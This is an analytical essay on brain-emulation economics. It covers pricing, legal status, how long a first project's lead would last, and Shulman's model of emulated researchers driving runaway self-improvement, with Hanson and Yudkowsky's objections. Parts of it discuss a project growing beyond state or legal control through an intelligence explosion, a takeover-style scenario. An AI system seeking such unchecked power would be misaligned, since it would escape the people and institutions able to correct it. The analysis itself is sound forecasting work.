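A regulator would have to decide whether a company may kill a willing volunteer, whether an emulation of a lawyer may practise law, and who pays when it makes a mistake. Hanson doubted that a ban would last, arguing that without harsh worldwide enforcement the profits would create a large black market. Such a market seems unlikely for early emulations, since an illegal operator would have to hide 20,000 advanced chips to run a single worker. An emulation that ran on 100 chips would be much easier to hide, so a ban might work for years and then start to fail at about the time emulations became competitive.

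Sellers would have to learn which customers want finished tasks at a fixed price and which want a worker who comes to know their business. Each customer of the second kind would need a separate copy, and the seller would have to save its state whenever it stopped running. At the forum post's prices for cloud storage, saving 3.5 petabytes would cost $70,000 a month, while a month of full-time work at $200 an hour would bring in about $32,000, less than half as much. Storage on the seller's own equipment would have a one-time cost of $35,000 to $175,000, and saving only the synapses that had changed would reduce this further. Either way, a worker with its own memories would cost more to supply than a fresh copy for every task.

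Customers would also have to change how they work. An emulation that runs at five times human speed during office hours does five weeks of work between weekly meetings. If a colleague takes a day to answer its question, it loses a week of its own working time or has to pause. A firm that gave it a departing employee's job and changed nothing else would waste most of what it was paying for.

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) offers a way to avoid most of these delays. The project could buy a company and use its website to sell music, games and books internationally, without mentioning that emulations had made them. The emulations would never leave the project's computers. As costs fell, the emulations could also earn money from telephone services, such as sex lines. Customers wouldn't know they were dealing with emulations, so they wouldn't have to accept them as colleagues.

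This plan would avoid the customers' reluctance, but the work would still have to earn more than it costs. A novel that takes 1,000 subjective hours to write would cost $40 million at $40,000 an hour. Even at $200 an hour, it would cost $200,000, more than most novels earn. Shulman assumed that fast emulations would produce work of extraordinary quality, but a faithful emulation starts with only the talent of the person scanned. Large computer games and business software seem better prospects because their budgets are bigger.

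He also thought a secret project could convince billionaires to lend it computing power by writing a complex text on any subject immediately after they asked. That demonstration would be much less convincing in 2026, when an ordinary chatbot can do the same.

### Selling or holding back

A project that can sell emulations at a profit can also choose to wait. Hanson thought the revenue from selling would outweigh the risk of leaks, but Shulman thought a firm that cared only about profit would do better to wait. He argued that while the firm alone knew how to make cheap emulations, it could use them to make even cheaper ones, greatly increasing the value of its monopoly. If it sold the technology, competitors would copy it and drive down prices.

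Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services or products. For early emulations, selling services may be the only practical choice, since few customers could supply the thousands of chips needed to run a copy. It also weakens Shulman's reason for waiting, because the seller keeps the software. Secrets could still leak through employees and suppliers, and the emulations might tell customers how they are run, particularly if the project chose them for skill rather than loyalty.

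Hanson answered that when a firm uses its own emulations for research, the cost is the revenue it could have earned by selling those hours of work.

A project can earn more by waiting to sell if its lead over rivals is long enough. Suppose an emulation costs $100 an hour to run and sells for $200, and the project has customers for 10,000 copies working 2,000 hours a year each. It can earn $2 billion a year by selling now. If it instead spends one year using its emulations for research, it halves the running cost and can then earn $3 billion a year. If profits disappear when a rival catches up after L years, selling now earns 2L billion dollars and waiting earns 3(L − 1) billion, so waiting earns more only if the lead is longer than three years.

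If leaks always let rivals catch up within a year of the first sale, selling now earns at most $2 billion, and waiting is better once the lead exceeds one year and eight months. With a lead of one year, about what Hanson expected, waiting loses money with or without leaks. Their disagreement about selling is therefore largely about how long the lead would be. A project with plenty of chips could also sell some emulations and use others for research.

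Shulman had another reason to expect delay. If the head of a company believed that releasing emulations would soon overturn the economic system in which profits can be spent, the profit motive for releasing them would be weak. Shulman also expected governments to seize the project before the company decided whether to release emulations.

### Why the first project may not sell first

Making a faithful emulation and selling a cheap one take different skills. The first depends on microscopes and neuroscience. Hanson emphasised that the second depends on thousands of small production details and on good relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators. A group that wanted only the prestige of being first, like the one Miller imagined, might have no plan for selling emulations. A rival with better software could reach the market years before that group, even if it made its first emulation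 a year later.

The first seller may also lose its position. Hanson expected early emulations to have an advantage, because they could fill many kinds of job and build up experience. But the first seller chose its volunteer before anyone knew what makes a good emulated worker, and a later entrant can choose with that knowledge. In a follow-up post, Shulman argued that small differences would then matter a lot. If one emulation produces 10% more per hour than another on the same chips, its owner can pay more for those chips, and the better emulation eventually takes over the whole occupation. The first seller could scan someone else, but it would have to pay for the scan and train the new person from the beginning.

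### Who keeps the income

The seller's income also depends on the emulation's legal status. If the emulation is property, its owner keeps the whole difference between the price of its work and the cost of running it. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) describe uploads owned by a fictional company, Horizen. These uploads have no copyright in what they create and cannot contract for it, and the company could force them to work endlessly by threatening to delete them.

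An emulation that is legally free but in debt would repay its makers out of its wages. If there are a million copies, each one's share of a $4 billion scan is $4,000, which it could pay off in a 40-hour week if it earned $100 an hour above its running cost. Investors who wanted to recover the cost of failed projects would ask for much more.

A fully free emulation could rent its hardware from whoever charged least and keep the rest of its wage. Its makers would then earn little more than a landlord does, and as more copies competed for work, the emulation's wage would fall towards its rent. Hanson may be right that legal status matters little for the economy as a whole, but investors would need to know what an emulation's status would be before they paid for the first scan.

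## How far ahead the first successful project would be

A project with a working emulation has to guess how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. On the invented figures used earlier to compare selling with waiting, a year of research before the first sale pays off only if the lead is longer than three years, or about twenty months if selling gives the secret away. Hanson doubted that the lead could be much more than one year.

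### Why Hanson expected a short lead

Hanson's reasons were that rivals would be using similar approaches, news of a success would attract enormous investment, and information would leak. He did not calculate the one-year figure from them.

Hanson's general list of factors, published six days earlier, gives mixed guidance. With many competitors, the best is usually only slightly ahead of the second best. But results vary more when competitors work for a long time before anyone scores them, and an emulation project works for years before it has anything to score. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky added that results also vary more when competitors use very different designs.

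In a simple model, the first project's lead shrinks as the number of successful projects grows. Suppose n projects each succeed at a random moment within the same period of T years. The first project's average lead over the second is then T/(n + 1) years. If five projects succeed over ten years, the average lead is twenty months, and there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the lead is longer than a year. If nine projects succeed over the same period, the average lead is one year.

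Hanson expected dozens of projects but thought most would fail. If fifty projects each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, only one succeeds in about 77% of the cases where any do. In those cases, no other project would have been about to succeed on its own, so whether the first project has a one-year lead depends largely on how quickly the others can make use of its success.

### What rivals could learn from a success

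Rivals might learn only that emulation works, learn how the winner did it, or obtain the working files. Each leak would shorten the lead by a different amount.

The winner would find it hard to hide for long that emulation works, especially if it wanted prestige or customers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, observes that merely showing that an invention is feasible can encourage others to develop it independently. How much the news helps depends on why investors had doubts. In the earlier example of a shared obstacle, there is a 90% chance that nobody can succeed, and otherwise each project has a 10% chance. One success rules out the obstacle and raises every other project's chance from 1% to 10%, so an investor can pay ten times as much for a chance at the same prize.

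If the projects' chances are independent, one project's success is no evidence about whether the others will succeed. Investors would have slightly less reason to back a rival, because the rival would have to share the market. Hanson's rush of investment therefore depends on the projects sharing their main uncertainties or on the winner's methods leaking. The first is a reasonable assumption, since all the projects rely on the same neuroscience.

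James Miller pointed out in the same debate that a firm with an inferior emulation design could raise as much money as it wanted if investors expected it to profit in the long run. But turning that money into an emulation would take time. Fewer than 500 people were working directly on the problem in 2025, so a new competitor couldn't hire an experienced team in a few months. The new investment would mostly help rivals that already had staff and microscopes.

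Leaks about the winner's method could help more, depending on what the winner had done differently. If it had found better update rules, a rival with a good scan could put them into its own model and start testing immediately. But if the winner had stained for a molecule that everyone else had ignored, the rivals' scans would lack the necessary information. Rivals could not rescan the same brains, so each would need another volunteer and another scan. By the forum post's estimate for improved expansion microscopy, scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscopes a year, so a rival with 4,000 would need four years.

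Hanson conceded that retooling would slow rivals down, but they might have to retool even if there is only one broad approach. Two projects can use the same microscopes, kind of tissue and equations but differ in the one stain that turns out to matter. Bostrom likewise thinks a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it can watch the leader closely. He compares a follower to a cyclist who has dropped too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the riders ahead. A project with older equipment may be unable to use the leader's latest discoveries.

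A rival would gain most from stealing the working files, because with the complete model it would not need a scan or any neuroscience of its own. The files would be awkward to steal, since the saved state of one emulation takes up about 3.5 petabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about a month, and carrying it out of the building would take nearly 120 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The thief would also need tens of thousands of chips to run the emulation, and the emulation might refuse to work for the thief. The update rules would probably be a much smaller file, and a rival with its own scans might want them almost as much as the complete model.

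### How long secrets last

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the hedge fund Renaissance. He said that armed forces have kept many secrets for much longer when their members supported the organisation's aims. He thought this also explained why the Manhattan Project, many of whose scientists supported communism, struggled to keep secrets from the Soviet Union but had more success with counterintelligence against Nazi Germany.

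Hanson answered that his claim was about the size of leads, and that he had never said nobody keeps secrets. He had said only that human projects leak far more to one another than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. That is true, but it barely limits how long a lead could be, because chimpanzees have still not copied farming or writing. A project could leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees and still stay five years ahead, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a lead of one year in particular.

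Shulman's commercial examples are also imperfect. Renaissance can trade on its methods without disclosing them, but a billion-dollar emulation project would employ thousands of people, by Shulman's rough estimate. It would also order specialised equipment from outside suppliers. His point about shared aims is more persuasive, because a national project whose staff believed in its mission would probably leak less than a company whose staff expected a better offer from a competitor.

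Even a well-kept secret doesn't guarantee a long lead, because someone else may have the same idea. Bostrom gives an example from public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academic researchers independently discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

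### Leads in earlier races

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published survey data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their technology. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

These figures seem to support Hanson, but a firm that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators took about 70% as long as the innovator to get from the start of applied research to the first sale, and spent about 65% as much. If the first emulation had taken ten years, a newcomer at the average ratio would need seven. A rival that was already halfway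 there might need much less.

Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the original work. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator's patents didn't reveal practical knowledge it had gained from making related products. Emulation would probably involve a lot of this kind of knowledge, such as how to preserve and stain a whole human brain without spoiling part of it. Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%.

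An emulation company might keep its methods secret for longer than manufacturers like those Mansfield studied. A competitor can buy a manufacturer's new machine and take it apart, but a customer who hires an emulation by the hour never receives the software.

Studies based on citations find longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long American firms took to cite one another's work, and found that the most common delay averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A firm usually hears of an idea well before it publishes something that cites it, so these figures are closer to the time needed to build on an idea than to learn of it.

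Bostrom looked at races between the United States and the Soviet Union in the twentieth century.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
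| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The gap for the hydrogen bomb doesn't match the years beside it. It fits better if the Soviet date is November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb, rather than 1953, when it tested a less advanced design. The gap for human spaceflight also depends on what counts as success. The first American flight, in May 1961, didn't reach orbit, and the first American orbit came ten months after the Soviet one. People could similarly disagree about whether an emulation that talks but can't learn should count.

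The six gaps average about 26 months, but none is close to that or to one year. Three are four months or less, and three are at least three years. Six races between the same two governments are a small sample, and Hanson expected many more competitors. Still, the atomic bomb shows that a rival can know a great deal and remain far behind. Soviet spies obtained secrets from inside the Manhattan Project, but the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. The Soviet Union also had to produce the uranium and plutonium. Similarly, an emulation project that learned its rival's methods would still need thousands of microscopes.

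AI developers have had much shorter leads. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of what AI models can do. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best models whose files anyone can download had trailed the best models that companies keep private by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the gap seven or eight months.

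AI development looks most like Hanson's race, since several rich companies use broadly similar methods and hire one another's staff. But part of the reason leads in AI are short wouldn't apply to emulation. An AI developer can ask a competitor's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. An emulation's answers would reveal very little about its synapses, so a rival would still have to scan a brain. AI companies are also improving a kind of system they all already have, whereas the first emulation project would have something none of its rivals had built.

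Bostrom concludes that the leading project in a strategically important technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead. Hanson's figure of one year is well within that range and is a reasonable guess. But the range also includes four months and four years, so his figure is too uncertain to rule out a lead long enough to make waiting profitable.

### Which piece arrives last

An emulation needs scanning, modelling and computing, and the three may mature decades apart. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that the order in which they mature affects how much warning people get. It also affects how many copies the winner can run and what a rival needs to catch up.

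Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered a similar question about AI. They began with a common forecast that cheap computers would surpass the human brain within several decades, that the right software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. Sandberg summarised their argument in an essay, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the only obstacle, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies. If the obstacle is a lack of ideas, hardware will keep improving until the ideas arrive. There will then be a hardware overhang, meaning that much more computing power is already in place than one system needs, and the makers could run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

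Sandberg thought that ideas were probably the limit, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. AI has since gained far more from larger computers than that record suggested. But he also argued that some research can't be hurried, because 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. This applies to brain science, where finding out how a synapse changes over a month takes a month, however many assistants the laboratory hires.

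#### Computing last

If researchers had good scans and equations and were waiting for a large enough computer, they would probably have emulated smaller brains already, and anyone could estimate when emulating a human brain would become affordable. The first human emulation would run slowly on one of the world's largest computers.

The project willing to spend the most would then succeed first. If the memory that a given sum buys doubles every 2.2 years, a project with r times its rival's computing budget can start 2.2 × log₂(r) years earlier. Spending 37% more would put it one year ahead, and spending ten times as much would put it about seven years ahead. The lead could therefore be long even if there were few distinct approaches and many leaks.

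But such a lead would have little commercial value, because the emulation would be far too expensive to sell and rivals could run their own long before the price fell to the level of wages. This order of events is closest to Hanson's account, in which the leader first makes an emulation work and then has to make it cheaper.

#### Modelling last

If the update rules are the last thing missing, success could come with little warning. A comment in the reading group compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better tools produce nothing of value until the lock opens and everything inside becomes available at once. This exaggerates a little, because partly correct rules might produce a useful animal model, but a human emulation with badly wrong rules would have hardly any market.

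The size of the overhang depends on how long modelling takes. If engineers kept every synapse, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 900 human emulations, each costing $88,000 an hour. If memory per dollar kept doubling every 2.2 years for another twenty years, the cost would fall to about $160 an hour. That is less than the $200 an hour a senior professional earns, so a first working emulation built then could be marketable straight away. Rivals would not have years to catch up while the first project cut its costs.

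The software might also be easy to make more efficient. Bostrom reasons that if computing is plentiful during development, programmers will pay little attention to efficiency. After the breakthrough, they could quickly make the emulation even cheaper to run, which supports Hanson's expectation of large early gains.

Sandberg warned that a sudden breakthrough with a large overhang gives the first mover a strong advantage. But such a breakthrough would also be the easiest kind to copy, since it would consist mainly of knowledge. If the rules leaked, a rival with its own scan and enough chips could catch up within weeks. If they stayed secret, the lead could last for years, until someone rediscovered them, as the academic cryptographers did.

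#### Scanning last

If everything is ready except the scan, the pace depends on equipment. Bostrom imagined an industrial site with hundreds of fast scanning machines, and the forum post's estimate of 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan suggests a larger one. A project of that size would be hard to hide from suppliers, so competitors would probably know about it before it finished.

Knowing about the leading project would not help its rivals much unless they had ordered microscopes of their own. A rival that waited for the winner's announcement would have to buy and install the machines, find a volunteer, spend a year scanning and then trace the neurons. It would be at least two years behind, and probably more. Meanwhile, the leader could make as many copies of its one finished emulation as the available chips could run. Stealing the files would be the only quick way to catch up.

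#### The likely order

By 2026, computing was ahead of scanning and modelling, if a human emulation needs no more detail than a few compartments per neuron. One emulation would take tens of thousands of chips out of a world total of about 40 million. Scanning was much less advanced, but researchers could describe machines that could scan a human brain and estimate their price. In modelling, nobody knew how to work out the update rules or how many measurements that would take. The roundworm's wiring had been known for forty years, but nobody had built a faithful emulation of the worm. This suggests that modelling will be the last problem solved, the outcome Sandberg hoped to avoid when he warned that emulation might be held up by the neuroscience.

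It could be wrong if a faithful emulation needs far more detail. If the model has to follow individual proteins, no existing computer is close to powerful enough to run it, and computing power would probably be the last requirement to be met.

Even if modelling is the last problem to be solved, scanning a human may still come later, because a sensible project would not spend billions of dollars and end a volunteer's life until it had a working mouse emulation. Bostrom thinks a successful mouse emulation would let observers judge very precisely how far away a human one was. Rivals would see the result and start ordering microscopes at about the same time, which would keep any lead fairly short. The exception would be a project that had gambled on scanning a person years earlier and happened to record everything the model needed. It could have a human emulation running soon after the mouse,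 while its rivals were still waiting for their microscopes.

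## Whether emulated researchers would widen the lead

The first successful project might be a few months or a few years ahead of its nearest rival. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Carl Shulman argued that this lead would become self-reinforcing once an emulation could do an engineer's work for less than an engineer's pay, because the project could then staff its own research with copies. A fast emulation could learn an unfamiliar field sooner than the project could hire and train a person, and the project could then copy it many times. Expert staff would no longer be scarce, and only computing hardware would limit the research.

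Emulated researchers would work on reducing the computing power an emulation needs. Each improvement would let the same hardware run more researchers, who would find further improvements. A rival that still relied on human staff might never catch up.

### Shulman's model

Shulman described this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulation's design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate

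ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is the number of researchers at work. If an emulation needs 100 H100-equivalents, e is 0.01 per chip, and a project with two million chips adds 20,000 researcher-years every year.

Shulman didn't say what function e(s) might be, and a commenter asked for someone to explain the passage with equations. A simple choice is e = k × s^a, where k is a constant and a is roughly the percentage by which efficiency rises when accumulated research grows by 1%. What follows from that choice is an illustration and not Shulman's own result. For any a other than 1, the solution is

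s^(1−a) = s₀^(1−a) + (1 − a) × h × k × t

where s₀ is the knowledge at the start and t is the time since then. If a is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If a is exactly 1, the solution is s = s₀ × exp(hkt), and knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If a is above 1, the right-hand side of the first formula reaches zero at a definite moment, and s becomes infinite.

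The table starts all three cases at the same pace, one that would double knowledge every year if growth were exponential.

| a | Knowledge after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until an emulation is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 7.5 times | 26 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 10.6 times | infinite after 2.9 years | 1.5 years |

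The cases barely differ in the first year, so a project could not easily tell from its early progress which one it was in.

Shulman wrote that increasing the hardware tenfold would bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". In this version of the model, hardware is always multiplied by time, so ten times as much hardware produces the same progress ten times faster. With a = 1, knowledge doubles in about five weeks instead of a year, but growth is still exponential. With a = 0.5, the percentage growth rate still falls over time, however many chips the project has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model of AI research. In the simplest version of that model, more computing or more staff speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvements amplify one another.

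Shulman also said that steady doubling would need a different function for each amount of hardware. That is true for a particular doubling time, such as one year, because k would have to fall as h rose. But when a = 1, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling at some pace. His explosion could still happen if a is low at first and rises later, perhaps when the researchers understand the brain well enough to redesign it. In that case, more hardware would make a rise sooner.

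When the formula predicts infinite knowledge, that is a sign it no longer applies. By one estimate mentioned earlier, matching the brain's cognitive work takes about ten H100s. If an emulation already runs on 100 chips and ten is the minimum, its cost can fall only tenfold on the same hardware. With a = 1.5, the project reaches that minimum in eighteen months, and after that its workforce grows only as fast as its supply of chips. Burtsev likewise finds that a period of self-amplifying progress can end when the remaining improvements become too hard. It might start again after a major scientific advance.

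### Delays and bottlenecks

The equation assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much useful research in a year. If output rises only with the square root of their number, ten times as much hardware makes research about three times faster. Runaway growth also becomes harder to reach, because each gain in efficiency adds less research, so *a* has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

Copies of one person might do worse than this. Ten thousand engineers with the same training and habits are likely to try the same ideas first. The project could cheaply give them different specialities by training a few and then copying the graduates, but they would still tend to overlook the same things as the original person.

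Testing takes time as well. At five times human speed, a year-long test for slow faults in learning or mood takes about ten weeks, even if the project has the hardware to test a thousand changes at once.

Burtsev models the effect of such a delay using a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify one another. However much research the project does, the extra gains can multiply by no more than this number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a ten-week cycle, they can't double faster than every ten weeks, so the five-week doubling in the example would be impossible. A project could skip the long tests, but it would risk filling its research department with copies that all developed the same fault.

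Some savings also matter less once others have been made. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a process has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one. Progress is fast until the other part accounts for nearly all the cost. Emulation may have the same problem with memory. If storing synapses accounts for 80% of the running cost and arithmetic for 20%, researchers who make the arithmetic free cut the total by only a fifth.

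### What automated AI research suggests

AI companies already have a version of Shulman's loop, because their models help write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next models. Their experience is some evidence of how strong such a loop can be, though it comes from a different technology.

Cunningham and colleagues find the same three kinds of growth in AI research as in the example above. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the effects of its steps. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing from outside.

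The quantity in their calculation closest to a is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1, the boundary between growth that slows down and growth that speeds up.

However, the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for early-stage training of small models, to a factor of 10 a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple each year, the return could be from about 0.4 to 2.1. So even for AI, where there is far more data than for emulation, the evidence doesn't show which side of the boundary the return is on.

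Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, about 60% of what is needed. They concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

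The 9% figure is based on what AI engineers report about their own productivity, and these reports vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times for one of its models. The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an engineer who writes code eight times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

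Experiments also use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models it released. In Shulman's equation, all the hardware runs researchers and none runs their experiments. If an emulation project used the same share of its chips for experiments as OpenAI did, only about a tenth would be left to run researchers.

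Emulated researchers would have one advantage over the AI systems in this calculation. On these estimates, a 1% gain in AI algorithms adds about 0.6% to research effort, partly because people still do much of the work. A 1% gain in an emulation's efficiency would let the same hardware run 1% more researchers, each able to do everything the original engineer could. But better algorithms make AI models more capable as well as more efficient, whereas a more efficient emulation would give its owners only more engineers, or faster ones, unless they also learned to improve the mind.

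### Two rivals

Suppose a rival reaches the same starting point a year after the leader, with the same amount of hardware. If neither learns from the other, the rival goes through the same history one year later. The lead stays at one year as long as both continue, whatever the value of a. But a one-year lead can represent very different amounts of progress, as the table shows.

| a | Leader's knowledge relative to the rival's after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
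|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 4.5 times | no limit after 2.9 years |

With a = 0.5, the cost of the rival's product gets closer to the leader's each year. Hanson's picture of competing firms then fits well, even though both firms use their own emulations for research. With a = 1.5, the leader's knowledge goes to infinity when the rival's has grown only about eightfold. A real project would reach some physical limit first, but it could do so while its rival was still far from it. Shulman's prediction therefore depends on high returns to research, not just on the use of emulated researchers.

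Leaks reduce the leader's advantage, but they limit it less when knowledge grows faster. Suppose the rival learns everything the leader knows a year later, which is about how long Mansfield found it took for details of new products to leak. If knowledge doubles every year, the leader can know at most twice as much as the rival. If it doubles every five weeks, it doubles about ten times in a year, and the leader can know about a thousand times as much. So even if Hanson is right that information would leak as quickly as it does now, he could be wrong about how much this would limit the leader's advantage.

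Leaks can also speed up everyone's research. Burtsev shows that several organisations can form a self-amplifying group even when none could sustain the process alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two rival firms leads to further improvements worth 60% as much at that firm and 50% as much at the other. Neither firm could sustain the process alone, but across both firms each improvement leads to further improvements worth 1.1 times as much. If the leader stopped all exchange of ideas, it would keep its secrets but lose this help.

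In the model, hardware matters more than a short head start. A rival with m times the leader's hardware that starts L years later catches up L/(m − 1) years after it starts, so a rival with twice the hardware makes up a one-year lead in one year. This holds for any value of a, unless the leader reaches the point of runaway growth first. Even with a = 1.5, a rival that starts a year late reaches that point before the leader if it has at least 53% more hardware. A project with a one-year lead and few chips is in a weaker position than Shulman's argument suggests, and would have good reason to seek a wealthy partner.

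### How many copies could run

Shulman thought a nation that backed the project could hand over a large part of its server farms. He wrote that since an emulation would cost less than a high wage, this "would enable many millions of copies to run at realtime speeds immediately".

The supply of chips could limit the number of emulations even if each one costs only $200 an hour to run. If each needs 100 chips, the estimated world stock of 40 million chips at the end of 2026 could run 400,000 copies, provided the chips were used for nothing else. A country that held half of the stock and gave half of its share to the project could run 100,000. Ten million copies would need a billion chips, 25 times the world's stock, and renting them for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $17.5 trillion.

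Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which would take it from 40 million to a billion in under three years. They warn that shortages of power and capital may slow the growth. If emulations don't become this cheap until the late 2030s or later, there may well be enough chips for Shulman's millions. He would then be right about the number, but the reason would be decades of investment in chip factories.

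A workforce of 100,000 would still be far larger than the field's in 2025, when fewer than 500 people worked directly on emulation. Copies could also work longer hours than people. A later paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), suggested saving an emulation when it is most alert, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. Hardware that ran rested copies around the clock would provide nearly 8,800 hours of work a year, compared with about 2,000 from a person working full time.

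It is less clear that this would be enough for rapid doubling. Suppose the project employed 3,000 people for ten years before its emulations became affordable, so it starts with 30,000 researcher-years of knowledge. It would need about 21,000 emulated researchers, or 2.1 million chips, to begin at the pace in the first table. A government or one of the largest technology companies could probably obtain that many chips. Beginning ten times faster would require 21 million chips, more than half of the 2026 stock. Round-the-clock copies might reduce this to about five million, but only if the research divided neatly into short tasks for workers who remember none of the earlier tasks.

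### The argument over cheap research

Hanson accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion". He said a firm that can make something for less than its selling price earns a profit, but having wealth doesn't make a firm better at finding ways to get more wealth. Anyone else with money can pay for research too.

In his reprinted exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky replied that the firm with the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research, because it buys its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that research has an opportunity cost, since the firm can't sell the hours its emulations spend on it. He added that if supplying yourself at cost were such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to buy from one another at wholesale prices. In practice, he said, conglomerates tend to set bad internal prices and are usually more efficient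 when broken up.

Suppose an hour of an emulated engineer costs the leader $100 to run and sells for $200. Yudkowsky would put the leader's research cost at $100 an hour, half what a rival pays at the market price. Hanson would put it at $200, the same as the rival's, because the leader gives up a $200 sale each time it keeps an hour for itself.

Hanson is right if the leader could have sold that hour for $200. Early on, it often couldn't. Regulators may not have approved emulations yet, or customers may have little use for them. And if the leader put thousands more engineers on the market, the price might fall to $120. When the leader can't sell hours at a good price, it gives up little revenue by using them for research. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest before the market is ready, a slow period that Hanson himself expected.

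Hanson's answer also assumes that the rival can buy the same labour. The leader has no reason to rent its best emulation engineers to a rival. Even if it rented them out, they would run on the leader's computers, and the rival would have to show them its secrets. The rival therefore has to rely on human engineers, who are few and take years to train. The leader can have as many engineers as its hardware will run, which seems a bigger advantage than a lower price per hour.

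Shulman put most weight on being the only project that knows how to make emulations that cost less than people. That project gets far more research for each dollar than anyone else, but only until a second project can do the same. If that happens within a year and knowledge doubles once a year, the leader gains one doubling from having been the only project with emulated researchers.

Cheaper research would also matter less if, as James Miller argued, a promising rival could raise all the money it needed. Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust the firm to repay them. A firm that had used a loan to achieve an intelligence explosion would be beyond the reach of any court, so its creditors "would need to rely on the honor of the debtor". A firm asking for such a large loan might also attract a government that wanted to seize its technology.

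Miller is right about ordinary commercial competition, where the laggard's problem is time. Shulman's objection matters only if the loan might make the borrower more powerful than the state. It applies as much to the leader's borrowing as to the rival's, but not to a rival financed by its own government, which can accept the risk of never being repaid in money.

### Governments and the danger of a race

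Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it in private hands, and thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. His reasons were that emulation would upset the military balance and drive wages below what people need to live.

Nationalisation could turn a modest lead into a large one. A private firm with 1% of the 2026 chip stock could run 4,000 emulated researchers at 100 chips each, and the hypothetical country with half of the stock could give the firm 25 times as many chips. But seizing a famous company would also show every other government how important the technology was, and some of them could then support rivals with similar amounts of hardware.

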